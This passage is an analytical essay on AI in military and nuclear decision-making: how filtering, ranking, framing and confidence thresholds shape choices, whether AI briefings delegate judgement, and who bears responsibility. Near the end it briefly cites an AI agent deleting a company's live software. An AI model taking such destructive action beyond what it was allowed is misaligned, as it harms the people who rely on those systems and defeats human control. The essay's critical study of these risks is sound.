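Kahn and colleagues think the early reports of reviews lasting only seconds were probably wrong. Citing a later Washington Post investigation, they write that Israel's use of Lavender reflected the confidence levels its commanders had accepted. If so, the main problem may have been that commanders knowingly accepted a high rate of error, rather than automation bias in the officers reviewing each name. A reviewer who followed the rules would then approve many mistakes without trusting the machine too much.

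### How preparation can settle the outcome

A person can give every order and still have little effect on the result if the information they receive leaves only one sensible choice. Software can cause this in several ways, even when all the information it presents is accurate.

Filtering is the simplest way a machine's preparation of information can affect a decision. Suppose that 30 reports suggest an adversary is preparing an attack and 30 suggest it is holding an exercise. A program that searches for signs of attack passes on 90% of the first group and 10% of the second, so the officer receives 27 reports of an attack and 3 of an exercise. The evidence was evenly balanced, but the officer sees nine reports of an attack for every one of an exercise. An officer who knew both rates could divide 27 by 0.9 and 3 by 0.1 to find that there were originally 30 of each, but someone who has only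 asked a language model for a summary doesn't have those rates. The missed note about the school in Minab had a similar effect, although it may not have involved AI.

Ranking matters most when nobody has time to read the whole list. A president who has seven minutes and needs two for each option will consider only the first three the software lists. The order also depends on what the program counts. Suppose option A would destroy 90% of its targets and kill two million people, while option B would destroy 80% and kill 200,000. Ranked by targets destroyed, A comes first. If the program also deducts one point for every 100,000 deaths, A scores 90 − 20 = 70 and B scores 80 − 2 = 78, so B comes first. Choosing that deduction is a moral judgement, as is setting the alarm threshold in a warning program, and the president might never see it.

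Psychologists have good experimental evidence that framing changes choices. In 1981 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people about a disease that was expected to kill 600. When one programme would save 200 people for certain and another had a one-third chance of saving everyone, 72% preferred the certain option. When other participants read about the same programmes in terms of deaths, with either 400 people certain to die or a one-third chance that nobody would, only 22% chose the certain option. A briefing written by a language model must also frame the facts in some way. "The ship is carrying parts with several possible uses, including in centrifuges" and "the ship is carrying nuclear components" could describe the same cargo, but the second sounds much more like a reason to send soldiers.

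Confidence scores can mislead people when they are too high. The cut-off applied to them can also determine how much work reviewers have. Suppose a system scores a whole population with a cut-off of 0.9, and 2,000 people score above it, of whom 10% are innocent. Commanders want more targets, so they lower the cut-off to 0.7, which adds 8,000 people, of whom 25% are innocent. The list becomes five times as long, and the number of innocent people on it rises from 200 to 2,200. With the same staff, reviewers have a fifth as long to check each name.

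Lack of time strengthens all these effects, because people without time to check the original data have to rely on the summary, the order and the score. Commanders can sometimes give reviewers more time by hiring more staff or hitting fewer targets, but this is harder if the enemy is also using AI to move faster. An Economist article summarised in РБК's *Economist предупредил о риске войн, которые люди не успеют остановить* (2026) warns that fighting between two armies that use AI could escalate out of control because their systems can act before people have assessed the consequences. This is a prediction about future wars, since the armies in Iran and Gaza did not face an equally automated opponent.

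### How far this applies to nuclear weapons

Officers who assess nuclear warnings could be more sceptical of a machine's output than those who review bombing targets, or less. A reviewer who approves dozens of targets a day can slip into a routine. Officers at a warning centre almost never see an apparent attack, and they know that every previous one was false. The American crews of 1979 and 1980 doubted their displays, as did Petrov in 1983. Such officers might dismiss a real attack, so algorithm aversion may be as serious a risk in nuclear warning as automation bias.

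But officers handle routine data far more often than alarms. If a program sorts thousands of harmless tracks correctly every month, its operators may stop checking what it discards. Kahn and colleagues could not test this kind of mistake, in which people fail to act because the machine hasn't prompted them. Their participants received advice before they could revise an answer, so nobody had to notice a problem that the adviser had missed.

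The officials who stopped the boarding of the Chinese ship also had time that a president might lack. They could postpone the operation and re-examine the underlying intelligence because the ship would still be at sea an hour later. During a missile attack, delay can eliminate some of the president's options, so any such review has to happen within minutes or before the crisis starts.

Published near misses may make human checks look more reliable than they are, because people learn of them mainly when somebody catches the error. A false report that nobody questioned would look like any other report. Four sources describing one success therefore can't show how often reviewers catch errors.

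Armed forces could measure how well staff catch AI errors by planting false AI-produced items in exercises and counting how many the staff find. If they found all of 300 planted items, the organisers could be 95% confident that the staff would miss fewer than about 1% of similar errors under similar conditions. This is much easier than waiting years for evidence about real warnings. But participants who know they are in an exercise may look harder for tricks, so the organisers would have to mix the items with ordinary work over several months.

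The ship incident is most relevant to nuclear weapons because a boarding might have led to shots between China and the United States, which are both nuclear powers. Shots could have convinced each side's officers that a wider war was coming, and officers who already expect an attack have more reason to believe an alarm. A chatbot's mistake might therefore have led them to believe a false alarm, even with no AI in the nuclear command system.

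## Does using AI for information hand over judgement? The arguments and who is responsible

Delegating a question means giving another person or a machine the power to settle it. A president who let software order a nuclear launch would be delegating the decision, but Lin writes that nobody has seriously proposed this. Armed forces mostly want AI for information. In *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, Scharre and Depp (2026) return to their 2024 article on the opportunities and risks of using AI in the nuclear chain of command. They report that nuclear operations are now a lower priority at the US defence department, which is concentrating on AI for planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work. They consider China's 2024 promise of human control a valuable first step. In *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might*, Singer (2026) thinks researchers and policymakers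 have fixated on AI launching weapons and neglected more realistic threats.

It is much less obvious whether a president who reads an AI briefing has delegated anything.

### The argument that people keep all the judgement

The official view can be written as an argument:

1. AI is a set of mathematical and logical methods for processing information.
2. Methods have no intentions and no authority.
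3. A person gives every order.
4. Therefore, using AI for information delegates no judgement.

Lin accepts the claim about methods, describing machine learning as another way of programming a computer and as fundamentally statistics. One objection is that knowing what something consists of doesn't tell us what it can do. Brains consist of cells that exchange chemical and electrical signals, and brains can judge. A defender could fairly answer that people know from their own experience that brains judge, but have no comparable evidence about software. With that answer, though, the claim about methods does little to support the conclusion. Lin accepts that claim and still worries that leaders could depend too heavily on AI.

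The premise that software has no intentions or authority may also be true without showing that nobody has delegated anything. Two friends who can't agree on a restaurant can settle the question by tossing a coin, which has no intentions or authority either. The defender could reply that the friends had already judged both restaurants acceptable, so they left only an unimportant question to the coin. But it matters to a president whether missiles are really on their way, so letting software settle that question would mean giving up an important judgement, whether or not the software has intentions.

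Erskine and Miller argue in *Computer says, “war”* (2026) that language models don't deliberate, understand or seek the truth, and that they "always make things up" because they only predict which symbols are likely to come next. They worry that a leader who mistakes fluent text for reasoned advice will defer to it too readily. Their description understates how often current models are right, but people can also defer too much to an adviser who is usually right.

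Lin's best example concerns the premise that a person gives every order. He imagines a chain in which AI processes the satellite and radar data, assesses them and sends the national leader a high-confidence recommendation, with no other person involved. This would technically keep a human in the loop, but the leader would have no other information to base a decision on. A defender could point out that a president who fully believed the warning could still refuse to kill millions of people in return, and Lin himself says that wisdom, compassion and mercy have a role in such decisions. The leader therefore keeps the judgement about what to do but has given up the judgement about whether the attack is real.

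The conclusion follows only if giving the order is the only step that involves judgement. Otherwise, the argument shows only that people keep the power to authorise a launch.

### The argument that part of the judgement moves to the machine

The opposing argument is shorter:

1. Whoever fixes the content of a choice has made part of that choice.
2. AI can fix the facts, options and odds that a leader sees.
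3. Therefore, a leader who relies on AI delegates part of the judgement, even if a person signs the order.

Suppose a town council wants a new bridge. An engineer considers 40 sites and shows the councillors three, and they vote for one. Their vote is a real choice, but the engineer had already rejected the other 37 sites, perhaps because he cared more about cost than about noise for the residents.

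The opening premise is too broad, because it also covers the river, which limits where the bridge can go but makes no choices. The engineer, however, answered a question the councillors might have answered differently. Software takes over judgement in the same way when it answers a question that people would otherwise have to weigh. A program that reports an attack does this, while a satellite that records heat does not, because the program's alarm threshold depends on whether a missed attack or a false alarm is worse.

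Stefanovich expects people to remain involved in assessing the situation, making decisions and using weapons, but fears that officers will form their views solely from a machine's conclusions. He calls this much more threatening, apparently than the automatic retaliation he had just discussed. He also warns that an attacker could interfere with the systems that supply the data or prepare the decisions. An officer with no other source of information would be unlikely to notice.

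By contrast, Peters (2026), in *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons*, wants the Pentagon to use AI to understand how a war might escalate. Peters, of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank, imagines asking a model how China would respond if the United States destroyed a naval base on Hainan island with conventional weapons. In his invented answer, there is a 68% chance of large conventional attacks on American bases in Guam and Japan, a 20% chance that China does nothing, a 10% chance of a nuclear strike on the base in Guam, and a 2% chance of one on Hawaii. Commanders would treat the forecast as "a single input", and humans would keep the authority to choose targets and courses of action. He argues that if AI can predict an adversary's reactions better than people can, it is irresponsible not to use it.

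Even when a president chooses how much risk to accept, a single estimate from a model can determine whether an attack goes ahead. In his example, the chance of a nuclear response is 10% + 2% = 12%. A president who would accept a risk of up to 5% would reject the attack at that estimate but could approve it if the estimate were 3%.

Peters's argument also depends on knowing that the model predicts better than people do. A planner could run a simulated crisis 1,000 times and find that China used nuclear weapons in 120 of them. The model's long-run rate would probably lie between 10% and 14%. More runs would narrow this range, but they would not show whether Chinese leaders would behave as the model does. RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War* reports hundreds of such simulations with a language model and describes their goal as exploration, not prediction.

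Real events may not provide a test either. *Integrators at war* (Müller, Chiodo and Sienknecht, 2026) compares AI advice about war with secret codes. A code has failed if the enemy reads the message and acts on it. But if a government attacks first because AI interpreted troop movements as preparation for an invasion, it may never learn whether the invasion was coming.

Lin offers six signs that a nuclear use of AI carries less risk:

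- mistakes would do little harm
- companies already use AI for something similar
- people have time to review the output
- they can check it against a clear truth
- the rest of the system can work without it
- safeguards exist against the worst failures

Peters's forecast does well on some of these, since planners could run it long before a crisis and could work without it. But the stakes are enormous and nobody can check the answer. Lin considers AI poorly suited to judging intent, and better at optimisation than at recommending courses of action. He does not oppose all AI in nuclear forces, and suggests that it could strengthen human control by flagging possible concerns about people with access to the weapons, which a person would then review.

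Some commanders may want more from AI than an input to their decisions. Jacquelyn Schneider, a Stanford war-gaming specialist, says in Kritik Bakış's *The AI Doomsday Machine Is Closer to Reality Than You Think* that she has heard senior commanders ask for someone who can use AI analysis of war games to "tell me what the solution is" in a crisis.

### Human staff have always prepared the information

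Presidents have always relied on officers, analysts and planners to prepare their information and options, so if relying on prepared information delegates judgement, they were delegating it long before AI. Müller and colleagues describe AI as taking over existing jobs at three levels. It could do the work of junior staff by spotting enemy vehicles in images, of trained analysts by finding patterns in movements or communications, or of senior analysts by setting out likely scenarios and recommendations.

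This is a strong reply, but making it means giving up the claim that no judgement is delegated. An analyst who concludes that an adversary is holding an exercise has weighed the evidence. If a program that can't judge takes over her job, that weighing is lost, except for whatever the program's designers weighed when they built it. Someone who insists that AI only processes information should therefore be more worried about replacing analysts with it than someone who thinks it can judge.

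The philosopher Karina Vold, whose work Erskine and Miller summarise, suggests that AI could help commanders by narrowing and prioritising options and by compensating for tiredness and emotion. In *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare*, Filler (2026) argues that refusing to use AI could also be an abdication of responsibility if the AI could reasonably have reduced harm to civilians.

Zatsepina (2026), in *Waltzing into uncertainty*, reviews claims that AI could make nuclear deterrence safer by detecting threats more reliably or helping leaders explore an adversary's motives. She replies that these benefits depend on transparent algorithms, agreed protocols and mutual trust, which rarely exist. Her reply is convincing for joint projects such as crisis communication, but less so for a better missile classifier, which could reduce false alarms whether or not the other side trusted it.

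In the longer term, people may lose the ability to do the work themselves. In *AI-optimized violence and the suffocation of moral and political wisdom*, Renic (2026) fears that leaders who rely on AI in decisions about war will fail to develop the wisdom those decisions require. Something similar could happen to staff, because senior analysts learn partly by doing junior work. An agency that automates the junior jobs may later have fewer people able to challenge the AI's output.

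### How AI differs from a human staff

The Irregular Warfare Center's *The Algorithm and the Bomb* describes the systems under development in all nine nuclear-armed states as faster, more confident and more opaque than the console Petrov watched in 1983. Most of those states publish too little to support a claim about all nine. Even so, relying on AI could differ from relying on staff because of its speed, its opacity, repeated errors, and the lack of a person to question or punish.

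Faster analysis can help or harm human judgement. If software cut the time needed to assess a warning from five minutes to two, a president could have three more minutes to think. But commanders could instead use the time saved to act sooner, leaving the president no extra time. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law compares a future "flash war" with the Flash Crash of 2010, when trading algorithms reacted to one another and drove share prices down, and people who intervened worsened the fall by selling too. Those algorithms could trade without human approval, however, so the comparison applies better to automated defences than to AI used for briefings.

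Human judgement can be opaque too, since an experienced analyst may be unable to explain a hunch. But she can usually say which reports she read and which she distrusted. A language model can also generate reasons when asked, but they may not describe what produced its output. Zatsepina points out that governments may still be keeping many nuclear near misses secret, so a model could be trained on a very incomplete record without anyone noticing the gaps. An analyst could have the same gaps in her knowledge, though she might be more aware that such secrets exist.

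A larger difference is that a model repeats the same error for everyone who relies on it. Suppose three analysts each miss a particular warning sign 10% of the time, independently of one another. All three will miss it 0.1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). If they all rely on the same model, and it misses the sign 10% of the time, they will all miss it 10% of the time, a hundred times as often. Real analysts are less independent than this because they share training and read one another's reports, so the actual difference would be smaller.

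Erskine and Miller expect a different problem. The United States has 18 intelligence organisations, many of them rivals, and each may develop its own AI. A president could receive AI assessments that contradict one another. The contradictions would at least reveal some errors, provided the agencies hadn't all built their systems on the same company's model.

A machine can't be held to account as a person can, and engineers can do less about this difference than about any other. Unlike a program, an analyst may lose her job over a careless report and can be called as a witness at an inquiry. Inquiries into past wars have also relied on minutes and memos. According to Erskine and Miller, Sarah Logan is concerned that AI could leave fewer such records to explain why a state went to war. She proposes borrowing rules of evidence from international criminal law to assign accountability when the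 records are incomplete.

### The responsibility gap

People usually remain responsible for work they delegate. Filler argues that in war, the moral burden of using force must stay with the humans who decide when and how to use it. In *The responsibility gap*, Matthias (2004) argued that machines that learn can break the link between delegating work and being responsible for it.

Matthias starts from the principle that people are responsible only for what they can control, which requires knowing the relevant facts and being free to choose. This is easy to apply to an ordinary product such as a candle. If someone uses it normally and burns down the house, the user is responsible, but if it explodes, the manufacturer is. A learning machine changes its own behaviour after it leaves the factory, so the manufacturer can't predict what it will do and the user may not understand it. Matthias concludes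 that sometimes nobody has enough control to be fairly blamed.

One of Matthias's examples is a program that only provides information. It looks for lung cancer in microscope images, and its designers made missed cancers very unlikely by accepting more false alarms. Having an expert check each diagnosis would defeat its purpose, because it is meant for places without an experienced pathologist. Matthias thinks people can't supervise a machine that has better information than they do or works too fast for them. Both could be true of missile-warning software.

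His argument is strongest for machines that keep learning while in use. Armed forces could restore some control by forbidding such learning in a warning system and testing a fixed version. But even a fixed neural network is hard to inspect, and an officer may still have no time to check its output.

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, applies the problem to war. He imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender, and considers whom a court could try:

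- **The designers** may have warned buyers that the machine could attack the wrong targets, and they can't control a machine that really makes its own choices.
- **The commander** accepted a risk by sending it, as someone does when firing artillery. But the more the machine chooses for itself, the less fair it is to blame the commander for its choice.
- **The machine** can't be punished, because punishment requires a capacity to suffer that no existing weapon has.

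Sparrow compares such weapons to child soldiers, who can act independently of their commanders but aren't fully responsible for what they do. He argues that using these weapons would be unethical because a just war requires someone to be responsible for each death.

Sparrow also anticipates the objection that a person will always approve the attack. In his example, AI interprets a fighter pilot's sensor data and displays nearby aircraft as friends or enemies, and the pilot shoots one down because the display wrongly labels it an enemy. Sparrow asks whether we can still hold the pilot responsible. A president who acts on a false AI warning is in much the same position, with far more lives at stake.

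Several writers reject Sparrow's argument. *No Such Thing as Killer Robots* calls his account incoherent because it describes a machine that makes real decisions but isn't responsible for them. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025), a handbook chapter, also denies that autonomous AI creates a responsibility gap. Other philosophers have suggested that a senior official could agree in advance to take responsibility for whatever the machine does. This would be fairer to the official, who would have volunteered, but it wouldn't help anyone check the machine's output.

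Sienknecht's *Institutionalizing proxy responsibility* proposes adding an AI oversight body to the process of deciding whether to go to war, so that particular people could take responsibility for what the machine produces. This could work well if the body could reject a system before anyone used it, but it could do very little in the few minutes after a missile warning.

People can be responsible for relying on something even if they couldn't predict exactly how it would fail, and this simpler answer covers most uses of AI for information. A driver who ignores worn brakes is to blame for the crash, even if he didn't know when or where it would happen. Similarly, a commander who adopts a poorly tested warning program is responsible for taking that risk. Sparrow accepts a version of this argument for existing weapons, which he compares to artillery. Today's classifiers and chatbots are much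 more like those weapons than like the aircraft he imagines.

Sometimes a program fails even though everyone was careful. Such failures may be accidents, like an honest mistake by a reliable scout. The Lieber Institute's *Responsible AI Symposium* suggests that the responsibility principle for military AI seems to hold decisions made with AI to a different standard from decisions people make alone. It is hard to see why a commander who reasonably trusted a program should be more to blame than one who reasonably trusted a scout.

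### How "it decided" and "it only processed information" shift blame

Saying "the AI decided" can excuse the people who used the system. Erskine and Miller warn that leaders who treat AI as a responsible agent may let themselves "off the moral hook" for a war. An article published by AIhub gives the example of an AI agent that deletes a company's live software. Saying the agent decided to do this hides that people designed its training, gave it permission to delete things and approved its use.

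Saying that an AI system "only processed information" can excuse the people who built or bought it. The phrase implies that the system is a neutral tool and that whoever acted on its output is responsible for any mistake. This is often unfair to an officer who had no means of checking the output. Küsters and Conradie argue in *How to Prevent the Guernica of AI* that oversight of military AI can nominally meet the requirement for a human in the loop while automation bias, bad incentives and opacity undermine it. The officer is then easy to blame for errors that he or she could do little to prevent.

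Müller and colleagues draw attention to "integrators", a group that both phrases leave out. Developers create an AI system, leaders and advisers use it, and integrators fit it into an existing organisation. Integrators include project managers, engineers and lawyers, and they are supposed to make sure users understand what the system shows them.

If a warning program reported an attack that wasn't happening, an inquiry might find that the developers had trained it on too few harmless launches and hadn't told the buyer. It might also find that the integrators had removed the display of raw radar data to save space, that the defence ministry had bought the program without testing it in a realistic exercise, and that the duty officer had confirmed the alarm in 40 seconds without consulting the satellite crew. Saying that the AI decided would excuse all of them, while saying that it only processed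 information would leave the officer with most of the blame, even though the officer could no longer see the radar data that might have exposed the mistake.

Matthias now puts more emphasis on the companies. He told The Irish Times (2023) that closing the responsibility gap means tackling firms such as Google and Apple. A defence ministry could start by requiring suppliers, in their contracts, to disclose a system's known weaknesses and keep records of its training and tests. It could also name the official who approved each use, so that investigators would know whom to question.
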